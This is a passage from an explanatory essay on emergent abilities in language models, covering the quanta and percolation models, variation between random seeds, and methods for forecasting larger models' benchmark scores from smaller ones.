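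More generally, if the frequencies fall as 1/k^(1+α), the loss that remains after a model has learned n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters N, its excess loss is proportional to 1/N^α, which has the same form as the size term in the scaling law.

The model also makes a prediction about data. The number of skills that appear often enough in D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so the excess loss should fall as 1/D^β, with

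β = α/(1 + α)

In the example, α is 1 and β is 1/2, so a hundredfold increase in text cuts the remaining loss about tenfold. For real models, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an α of 0.348. Under the simplest version of the quanta model, that would make β 0.258, but their fitted β is 0.366. The mismatch is evidence against that version, but it is not decisive, since the exponent for training text seems to vary with model size.

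Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to learn many artificial problems at once. Each problem was to determine whether a particular set of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned individual problems abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. They also examined the Pythia models' losses on individual tokens and found that some fell abruptly as model size increased, while others fell gradually. The gradual declines may depend on several skills, or on one that grows slowly.

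A smooth loss curve could be the sum of thousands of sudden jumps or thousands of gradual improvements, so researchers have to look at smaller groups of tokens to tell which occurred. Barez and colleagues describe a method that groups training examples whose losses fall at the same time. The method revealed concepts that models learned abruptly at identifiable points, though the overall curve showed no sign of them. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, similarly report a sudden shift from fragments to real words that the loss curve doesn't show, but in only one very small model.

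The quanta model also orders skills by how often they are useful and doesn't account for some skills depending on others. In BERT, for example, the grammatical skills didn't develop at all without the attention heads that support them.

### Connecting pieces of knowledge

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) studies a skill that depends on many facts at once. Suppose a model has read that men walk, that men can be stoic, and that lawyers walk. Since lawyers share a property with men, the model might infer that lawyers can be stoic without having read it.

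These facts form a network, with entities such as "lawyer" on one side, properties such as "stoic" on the other, and a link for each pair that the model has seen together. The inference is possible if a chain of links connects the two, here from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic". When there are few links, the network consists of many small islands. As random links are added, the islands merge, and beyond a certain density a single cluster takes up much of the network. This process is called percolation. For E entities and K properties, the threshold is at about

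links = √(E × K)

In the artificial language that Lubana and colleagues used, each class of things has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is about 400 links, or 0.25% of those pairs.

Just above the threshold, the size of the largest cluster grows from zero in proportion to the distance from the threshold. So the theory predicts a kink, like the one Du and colleagues found, rather than a jump.

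The researchers trained a small transformer on sentences from this language, with fresh sentences at every update. It learned the grammar within about 100 updates. At around 1,000 updates, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects can go together, and the loss dropped at the same time. Its ability to unscramble sentences improved shortly afterwards. Its accuracy at choosing descriptive properties stayed only slightly above the 10% that grammar alone would give until around 10,000 updates, then rose steadily to between 30% and 35%. Memorised pairs could account for 20% at most, so the model must have been inferring pairs it hadn't seen.

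If the number of links the model has seen grows in proportion to the number of updates, the number of updates needed to reach this last transition should grow as √K, so four times as many properties would require twice as many updates. The experiments matched this prediction for descriptive properties. The theory doesn't give the actual number of updates, so researchers have to measure the transition in at least one run before predicting it in others.

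Unscrambling scaled differently. For sentences with descriptive properties, the transition was delayed in proportion to K^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties meant eight times as many updates instead of twice as many. With 1,800 entities instead of 900, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues can't explain either exponent, though they suspect an interaction with other things the model is learning.

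### Predicting a named skill

Unscrambling words is also one of the tasks on which Wei and colleagues reported emergence in 2022. The percolation model gives the right exponent for the underlying knowledge but the wrong one for unscrambling, the task people would want to forecast, even in a language the researchers designed themselves. For a skill such as three-digit addition in a large model, nobody has a list of the facts involved or a map of how they connect.

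The quanta model would instead require a forecaster to know how much of the training text calls for three-digit addition and how many examples a language model needs to learn it. In the worked example, overestimating the frequency by a factor of two makes the predicted date too early by the same factor. Three-digit addition may also be several skills, such as adding digits and carrying, each with its own frequency. The quanta model explains why the overall loss gives so little warning of a new skill, but it doesn't predict which skill comes next.

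The timing of induction heads is the only case here that researchers can predict numerically before training a language model, because they knew the mechanism and had 35 models that had already acquired it. Barez and colleagues describe nearly all other evidence that internal changes give early warning as retrospective, since researchers identified the warning sign after seeing the skill appear. To predict three-digit addition the way they predict induction heads, researchers would first need models that can add, which might be small models trained on a lot of arithmetic. For an ability that no model has shown, they would have no data to fit.

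## Does a jump come at the same scale in every training run?

The formula for induction heads gives one time for each combination of batch size and context size. But two runs with the same design, size, data and settings can still have different seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training text. If one run learns a skill and the other doesn't, there is no single model size at which the skill appears.

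Most scaling plots can't reveal such differences because they have only one run per size. The Pythia family had one run per size until *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds for each of the five smallest models. Single runs are still common. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons of training methods that ran each method once, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses single runs for its main experiments, citing limited computing power.

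### Hundreds of copies of small models

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of each model for *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, which they later revised and renamed *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They could do this because the models were small, with about 200,000 to 50 million parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' estimate.

In one task, the model counts from one number to another, so "5, 9" should produce "5, 6, 7, 8, 9". The training sequences had up to 30 numbers and the test sequences had 60. In the other, the model adds two numbers, writing the last digit first, with labels that show which digits belong together. The training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40. The researchers trained models with 250 random seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition.

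At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with some runs doing well on the longer problems, others failing almost completely, and few in between. When one run was plotted per size, the shape of the curve depended on the seed. On the counting task, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 had the highest linearity. These are extreme cases from a large set, but an experimenter with only one seed could have gotten either.

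Models of different sizes start from unrelated weights even when they share a seed number, so the curve for seed 93 is a series of independent draws. It jumps where one model fails and the next succeeds. If every model happens to fall in the same cluster, the curve is smooth, because the typical score within a cluster changes gradually with size.

### What one run per size would show

Suppose a run either learns a skill and scores 100% or fails and scores 0%. The chance of learning the skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four model sizes. The table shows what different plots would look like, and its last column gives the chance of getting each result from one run per size.

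| Plot | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of many runs | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% | – |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | – |
| One run each, jump at size 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| One run each, jump at size 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| One run each, jump at size 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23% |

Someone who trains one model of each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which can come at any of three sizes. They have a 25% chance of seeing the score fall at some point as the models get larger, and a 4% chance of getting the same score from all four models. The gradual rise appears only in the average, which takes many runs to measure. At size 3, the standard error of the success rate is 15 percentage points with ten runs and 3.5 with 200.

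On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average over all runs rose more smoothly. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually.

In one exception, every run with two layers failed, but some runs with three layers suddenly did very well. The same happened when the researchers widened the model from one attention head per layer to two. They interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task. On the counting task, one-layer models of every width were nearly perfect at length 30 but failed at length 60 with every seed.

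So the chance of success is about zero up to some model size and then grows, rather than changing smoothly across all sizes. It is hard to establish whether the growth starts with a jump, because the number of layers can only change in whole steps. Most runs still fail at the minimum capacity, so an experimenter with one run per size would probably conclude that the task needs a larger model than it does.

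Random variation can also make larger models look worse. As the counting models became wider, their average score fell over part of the range and then recovered. The average among successful runs (in this experiment, those above 50% accuracy) rose throughout, but the overall average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The same effect might explain some of the dips that Wei pointed to.

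### Two clusters without a cutoff

Both tasks used exact-match scoring, which can exaggerate small differences. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded the lowest probability that a model gave to any correct token in a sequence, averaged over the test sequences. This measure has no cutoff, yet the runs still often fell into two clusters. The clusters also remained when they used loss. A dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the nearest single-peaked distribution, rejected a single peak with p < 0.001.

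Another of their tasks, in which a model learns to turn statements into questions, suggests how two clusters can arise. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, and both rules give the right answer on every question in the training data. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule wrongly produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model scores about 100% on such sentences if it has learned the correct rule and about 0% if it has learned the other. Other training sentences, which the model only has to copy, can favour the correct rule, but the seed also affects which rule it learns.

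### Relearning an exam

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues randomised only part of one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news articles and practice questions for MMLU.

In the first version of the paper, which had 20 copies per mixture, most copies scored near 0% when practice questions made up 5% of the data. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one that still failed and one that scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy did better than guessing. The revised version, which has 80 copies per mixture, also reports two clusters.

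The failing copies scored near 0%, far below guessing, which means they hadn't learned to give valid answers in the expected format. The original model scored 39.5% on MMLU, and the copies kept the trained values of most of its layers, so the experiment mainly measures how reliably a model relearns to express knowledge it still has. It doesn't show that models acquire the knowledge itself in a jump.

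With 10% practice questions, all 20 copies of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B beat guessing, as expected if larger models succeed more often. The evidence for two clusters in this model is less consistent. The first version of the paper reports a gradual rise without clear clusters as the share of practice questions grew from 0.01% to 0.5%. The revised version, based on 20 copies per mixture, reports clusters here too.

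### When a skill appears within a run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided partial randomisation by using the Pythia models, which EleutherAI and van der Wal and colleagues had trained from scratch. The study used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

In the copying test, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and must supply that token. In other tests, it must complete a word that appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people a sentence refers to. A run passed once the correct token became the most probable.

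All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million passed the copying test by the end of training, but some runs of the smaller models did not. The runs that passed did so at very different times, and larger models passed earlier on average. Comparing finished models shows only whether each one passed before training stopped, so a small model that failed might have passed with more training.

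The change was abrupt even without a pass/fail threshold. In an example from Baherwani's blog post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, the probability of the correct token rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. But for most of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a rise spread over several hundred steps would look like a jump.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text but gave one attention head its attention pattern from the later checkpoint, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for every head, then transferred the patterns of up to 16 of the most influential heads together. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the skill. On the copying test, one of these heads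 attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, much like the pair of heads that performs induction.

The result is good evidence that the attention patterns were the last thing the model needed for the skill. It doesn't show that the skill needs nothing else, because the earlier checkpoint was at most 1,000 steps behind and may already have had everything else. Another limitation is that the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same text.

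Larger models may learn such patterns earlier because they have more attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern on its own, so more heads make it likelier that one finds it. To put numbers on this, suppose that each head independently has a 5% chance of finding the pattern by the end of training. The chance that at least one of H heads finds it is

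chance = 1 − 0.95^H

which is 34% for 8 heads, 56% for 16 and 81% for 32. Each run either finds the pattern or doesn't, but the chance of finding it rises smoothly.

Experiments on an artificial task support the idea. The model had to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on three bits from an earlier list of 16. It learned the bits one at a time, in sudden steps separated by plateaus, and different seeds learned them in different orders. Adding attention heads lowered the final loss. When the researchers biased the attention towards the relevant bits, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the whole task almost at once. In a second task, the plateaus were longer when the model had to search through more text.

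Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size on when induction heads form. This could still be consistent with the finding that larger models learn skills earlier, because a head can form before it is strong enough to make the correct token the most probable one.

Each of the main tests is also a single piece of text, and a run can learn to copy different strings at different times. All ten of the largest models passed the main copying test, but only seven passed every copying example the researchers tried. In those seven, an average of 23% of the influential heads were the same for different strings, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A score averaged over many strings would rise more gradually than the probability for any one of them.

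### A jump in one run and a trend across many

These results partly support both sides of the argument over emergence. A single model can go from failing to succeeding over a short stretch of training, and neighbouring sizes can give completely different results, even under continuous metrics. Wei was right that better scoring doesn't remove every jump. But the size at which a jump appears depends partly on luck. The 2022 list of the smallest models with each ability came from one run per size, so a second set of runs might have given different sizes.

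As the critics argued, a gradual trend can underlie a jump. In these experiments, the trend is in the chance that a run succeeds, and a plot with one run per size can't show it under any metric. In a summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues write that the switch "isn't really sudden at all". That describes the chance of success above the minimum capacity, but not individual runs.

One failed run is also weak evidence that a model of that size can't learn a skill. If each run has a 30% chance of success, a single run will usually fail, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten runs will succeed.

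### Larger models

Benchmark averages usually vary much less between seeds than these skills do. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among 50 Pythia runs, and in both, the training loss had spiked. The averages hide some variation, because the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. On 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. On MMLU it was 0.6 points, but the models averaged 25.9%, which is close to guessing. They weren't near the threshold, so the small spread doesn't show that luck matters little at that size. If half of them had passed the threshold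 and scored 45%, the standard deviation would have been about 10 points.

The same ten models averaged 37.5% when they chose between the texts of the answers instead of the letters A to D. They evidently had some of the knowledge but couldn't yet use the format, as in the Qwen2.5 experiment. Madaan and colleagues also trained one model with 13 billion parameters for longer. Its score on the standard exam and the probability it gave to the correct option both jumped at around 800 billion tokens. With only one run, they couldn't tell whether another seed would have jumped at the same point.

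Other results at this scale are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between eight seeds of models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when all eight saw the data in the same order. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three seeds at 3 billion parameters had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Averages over many tasks can be this close even if the runs differ on a few of them.

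Variation between runs might also shrink as models get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones did not. The comparison averages over tokens, so it could miss a rare skill that only some runs have.

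Researchers who can't repeat a training run can estimate ordinary noise from a single one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the variation between a run's last few checkpoints predicts how much benchmark scores vary with the initial weights (R² = 0.82) and with the order of the data (R² = 0.86). This method wouldn't detect two clusters of runs, because the last checkpoints of one run will normally all be in the same cluster.

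The clearest evidence for random jumps therefore comes from simple skills in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, or from larger models that researchers had partly randomised. Zhao and colleagues call for tests on models trained from scratch. Researchers don't know how much the abilities of frontier models depend on the seed, because repeating such a training run even once would double its cost.

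## How well can a larger model's abilities be predicted from smaller ones?

An ability is easiest to forecast when smaller models already have it to some degree, because the forecaster only has to extend a curve. If every model so far has scored at chance, the forecaster has to predict when scores will start to rise. An ability that nobody has thought to test has no curve to extend. Most published successes are forecasts of abilities that had already begun to appear.

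### From compute to loss to score

Forecasters most commonly train small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and use it to predict the larger model's loss. They then convert that predicted loss into a task score, using a second curve also based on the small models. This conversion works only if models with equal loss have equal abilities, so the small and large models need the same training data.

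Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested the method on models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their second curve was

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here the error is the share of questions a model gets wrong, L is its loss on C4, and ε, k and γ are constants estimated from the small models. Six small models, which together took a twentieth of the compute used for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, were enough to predict that model's average error on 17 tasks. For the version trained on the RedPajama collection, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value.

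That result was partly luck. The same method was off by 2.94% for a model trained on another collection, and by 3.6% for a smaller model trained on much more text. Leaving out the largest of the six small models raised the original error from 0.05% to 10.64%.

Predictions for single tasks were much worse, missing by 2% to 82% of the true error rate. The worst was for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. The 17 tasks were also relatively easy to forecast, because the researchers included a task only if a model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance on it. That rule excluded tasks such as MMLU, on which models score near chance until they are larger.

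### Model ladders

Also in 2024, Meta's developers forecast Llama 3's accuracy on a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge, in two steps. They predicted the log-probability of the correct answers from training compute, then converted it into accuracy. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to eight benchmarks and reduced the compute it required.

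The "ladder" is a set of 16 small models used to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The small models come in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four versions of each size trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The first step predicts the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers per byte of text, from the number of parameters and training tokens. The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models.

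For both targets, the forecasts were within about 2 percentage points on MMLU, HellaSwag and two tests of everyday reasoning, PIQA and Social IQa. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, where they were 10 to 11 points too low. For a model with 32 billion parameters, forecasts from the same ladder were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, but the errors were larger overall.

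Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to predict which forecasts would fail. They compared how much a small model's task loss fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter target. The correlation across ten benchmarks was 0.82, but recalculating it from their table without Winogrande, a very noisy benchmark, gives 0.33. The fluctuations are therefore a weak warning sign.

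### A worked forecast

With the constants that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for HellaSwag, the first step is

task loss = 11.23/N^0.20 + 60.37/D^0.26 + 0.50

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second step is

accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73/(1 + e^(−12.74 × (task loss − 0.77)))

The table applies both formulas to four imaginary models, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The last column gives the accuracy if the actual task loss were 5% higher than predicted, which is about the first step's average error across the eight benchmarks (5.2% for one target and 6.6% for the other). The published constants are rounded, so the results are approximate.

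| Parameters | Predicted task loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.013 | 29% | 28% |
| 1 billion | 0.805 | 55% | 46% |
| 10 billion | 0.682 | 81% | 75% |
| 100 billion | 0.609 | 91% | 87% |

The smallest model scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so an error in its predicted loss hardly changes its accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, the same relative error lowers accuracy by 8 points. If the loss could be 5% higher or lower than predicted, the forecast of 55% accuracy becomes a range of 46% to 64%. The curve is steepest at a task loss of 0.77, where a change of 0.01 moves accuracy by 2.3 points.

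The actual forecasts for HellaSwag were good because the first step was unusually accurate, with errors of 0.3% and 1.2%. On other tasks, the second curve can be far steeper. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. A 0.6% error in the predicted loss led to a 2.9% error in accuracy.

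Even a perfect forecast of the average may describe no actual run if different seeds fall into two clusters near the threshold.

### When small models are still guessing

The models in the ladder choose between the texts of the answers, which avoids the threshold that small models face when they have to choose a letter.

With letters, the accuracy of both target models stayed at chance early in training, then rose quickly. Each model's rise came at about the same point on every task, around 70,000 steps (290 billion tokens) for the smaller target and 20,000 steps (170 billion tokens) for the larger one. Nothing in the ladder's results indicated when this would happen.

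Bhagia and colleagues could forecast these MMLU scores only by fitting the second curve to checkpoints of the target models themselves, taken after the skill had appeared. They had to wait until the smaller model was halfway through training and the larger one a quarter of the way through, but they could then forecast the final scores to within 0.4 points.

### Counting rare successes

A model that seems to fail completely may still succeed once in a thousand attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring such low success rates. For each question, the model keeps generating answers until r of them have passed a check, with r set to 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, the method can detect rates of around 0.001%.

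To extrapolate, they assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N, which gives

success rate = e^(−c/N^α)

where c and α are positive constants. Suppose a model with 30 million parameters succeeds in 0.01% of attempts and one with 300 million in 1%. The negative logarithms of these rates are 9.2 and 4.6, so the logarithm halves with each tenfold increase in size. The formula then predicts a success rate of 10% at 3 billion parameters and 32% at 30 billion.

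The researchers trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict how often the largest would write working programs. The prediction was off by 0.05%. But the largest model used to make it had 1.5 billion parameters, so the model being predicted was only 1.6 times as large.

The estimate r/K is also biased upward when success is rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and r is 1, r/K averages about 0.7% over many questions, because a few lucky early successes raise the average sharply. With r = 2, the average is about 0.2%. This bias is greatest for the smallest models and could distort the fitted curve.

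On some tasks, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula predicts, so its forecasts would be too low. Hu, Liu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. It therefore couldn't have predicted when the ladder's target models would begin to choose the right letters.

### Bringing the threshold forward

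Fine-tuning is another way to get a signal from models that still perform no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a model fine-tuned on examples of a task rises above chance at a smaller scale than one given only a few examples in its input. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured how far each amount shifted this threshold, and fitted an "emergence law" that predicts the threshold for models without fine-tuning. The method uses pre-training loss as the measure of scale and accuracy as the measure of performance.

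This method is a more direct way to predict when a known ability will appear than the two-step methods are. Snell and colleagues tested it on MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammar, all of which larger public models could already do. Using only small models, they accurately predicted in some cases whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would score above chance.

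A factor of four is small compared with many gaps between models, such as the 43-fold gap in compute between the two largest Gopher models. The forecaster also needs training examples for the ability being predicted.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) uses about 100 public models instead of training new ones. The method summarises each model's scores on standard benchmarks as a few numbers, called capability factors. In this account, model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into these capabilities. An S-shaped curve then relates the factors to the score on the task of interest.

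On this axis, several abilities that others had called emergent rose smoothly, and weaker models were enough to predict the scores of stronger ones. Simpler benchmarks also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

Capability factors can place models trained on different data on a common scale, which perplexity can't do reliably. But they are calculated from benchmark scores, which a developer can't measure for a model that hasn't been trained yet. To forecast that model's abilities, the developer first has to predict its capability factors from compute, and any error in that prediction carries over to the forecast of task performance, as an error in predicted loss would.

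### How many tasks follow a trend?

By 2024, researchers had shown that some forecasts work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* examined how typical these were, using all 46 tasks with results from Gadre and colleagues' experiments, including those outside the 17-task average. It classified a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

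Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, scores changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, rose abruptly, or fell as models improved. The forecast of the average was accurate even though most individual tasks in those experiments were irregular.

The 39% figure isn't a general rate for language models. The experiments included no model above 6.9 billion parameters, and a task can seem to have no trend simply because the models are too similar. For example, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy showed no trend against loss in one group of models but did in another group that covered a wider range of losses.

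Predictability also depended on details of the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer options per question. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a task one team found predictable will be predictable in their own tests.

### The cost of poor tuning

The first step can also fail, even though loss is much smoother than task scores. Lourie and colleagues traced many failures in small models to hyperparameters, the training settings that researchers choose, such as the learning rate. If the small models have poor settings, researchers fit the scaling law to losses that are higher than they should be.

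They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size before choosing the best:

| Settings tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to fit reliably |
| 64 | Visible law, but poor extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss for the smallest models, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million parameters. With four random tries, the chance of finding such a setting is about 28% for the smallest models and 73% for the 134-million-parameter models. Trying only a few settings therefore tends to make small models look worse than they are, which exaggerates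 the benefit of scale.

Small models can be tuned thoroughly because training them takes little compute. Training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million parameters each, because the number of training tokens grows with the number of parameters.

But tuning didn't remove the limits on extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to each of several samples of 128 well-spread runs. The laws agreed near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the loss that no model can get below.

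Uncertainty about the minimum loss a design can reach can change which design looks better for a large model. In one comparison of two places to put a transformer's normalisation steps, one design was better at every size tested. Scaling laws fitted with a separate minimum loss for each design predicted that the other would eventually overtake it, while laws fitted with a shared minimum predicted that it never would. The results from the small models weren't enough to determine which assumption was right.

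### Methods from 2026

Newer methods use more information than a single average loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's written solution and record its predictions at every token. They measure, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still rank the correct next tokens highly, so these measures can improve while its test score stays at zero. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics.

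In one test, researchers ranked 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on difficult reasoning benchmarks. They combined proxy metrics using results from four benchmarks, then used the combination to predict the ranking on two others. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

Patel and colleagues used tiny models, some with only 4 million parameters, to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better model at 1 billion parameters. They were right for more than 85% of pairs. Testing the small models directly on the benchmarks took about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The method is a useful advance because perplexity is a poor guide when training data differ, but it predicts only which dataset is better, not how well the larger model will score.

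Curves fitted to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a single OLMo-3-7B training run predicted scores at the final checkpoint of that run, about 18 times as far into training at 1.4 million steps. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. However, the proxy metrics were the most accurate on only five of the ten.

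*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network called NeuNeu. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes a new model's task scores from the first 20% of its training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts the score after a given amount of further training compute, with a range of uncertainty.

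NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that convert loss into accuracy, even though the curves were given the true future loss. NeuNeu also did better on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned only from much smaller ones. Its stated 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. Given the start of two training runs, it picked the one that would finish with the better score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the curves.

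About 90% of the improvement came from using the earlier task scores and a more flexible predictor, and 10% from the token probabilities. NeuNeu therefore mostly learns how scores tend to change once training is under way. It can't forecast a large model's scores before training starts. Hu, Pan and colleagues tested it only on tasks with fixed answer choices.

### The best score a compute budget can buy

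Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast how well a model can perform after fine-tuning. They collected results for thousands of public models and estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. They call this score the capability boundary and model it as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute.

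For 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on difficult mathematics problems. These are roughly the best scores developers have achieved, not the scores to expect from a typical model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the boundaries by fitting them to older models and checking what share of newer models fell below them. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point error matters, because a share of 96% would mean that twice as many models as expected had beaten the boundary. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

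Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters kept rising over the period their data covers, from 3% to 94%, while the best attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on compute alone would have missed most of this progress, because the gains came from better training methods and data.

The tests compared newer models with older ones only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so they show how long a boundary stays valid, but not whether it can be extended to a model with more compute than any before it.

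### Before an ability appears

The 2026 methods improve forecasts of abilities that already show up in some measurement. There is less evidence that anyone can predict when a known ability will first appear. Snell and colleagues' predictions reached at most four times the compute, and PassUntil works only if small models succeed occasionally and someone can check their answers. Proxy metrics might give earlier warning on hard problems, but Patel and colleagues tested their score extrapolation on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, not on the reasoning problems where small models score zero.

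An ability with such a threshold is probably not far off if PassUntil finds rare successes that become more common with model size, or if fine-tuning lowers the threshold to the size of existing models. If neither happens, the ability could still appear in the next model, or not for several generations.

These methods can't be applied to an ability that nobody has thought to test, because they need questions with known answers, a way of checking outputs, training examples or expert solutions. NeuNeu could forecast scores on 13 benchmarks that were not in its training data, but only because it was given each model's early scores on them. Even Dettmers's proposal requires researchers to know which internal feature to follow.

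Capability factors, which describe a model's general level, help predict only abilities related to the benchmarks used to derive them. Zhang and colleagues found that three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation between models on six benchmarks, and that only one of the three rose clearly with compute. A model with more compute will therefore probably do better on tasks that resemble those benchmarks.

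Once someone thinks of a test, they can run it on older models and saved checkpoints. In a pilot experiment, Hu, Liu and colleagues gave four small public models up to 10,000 attempts at each question in part of the emoji task. The models eventually got most of the questions right, although some film titles are common words that a model could guess by chance. Small models may therefore have shown early signs of an ability for years, but researchers can find those signs only once they know what to look for.

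## Is progress at the frontier smooth enough to plan safety measures around?

Nobody can yet reliably predict when a new ability will first appear, but developers and governments have to decide in advance when to test for dangerous ones. One option is to plan around broad trends in frontier models, the strongest models at any given time.

### Time horizons

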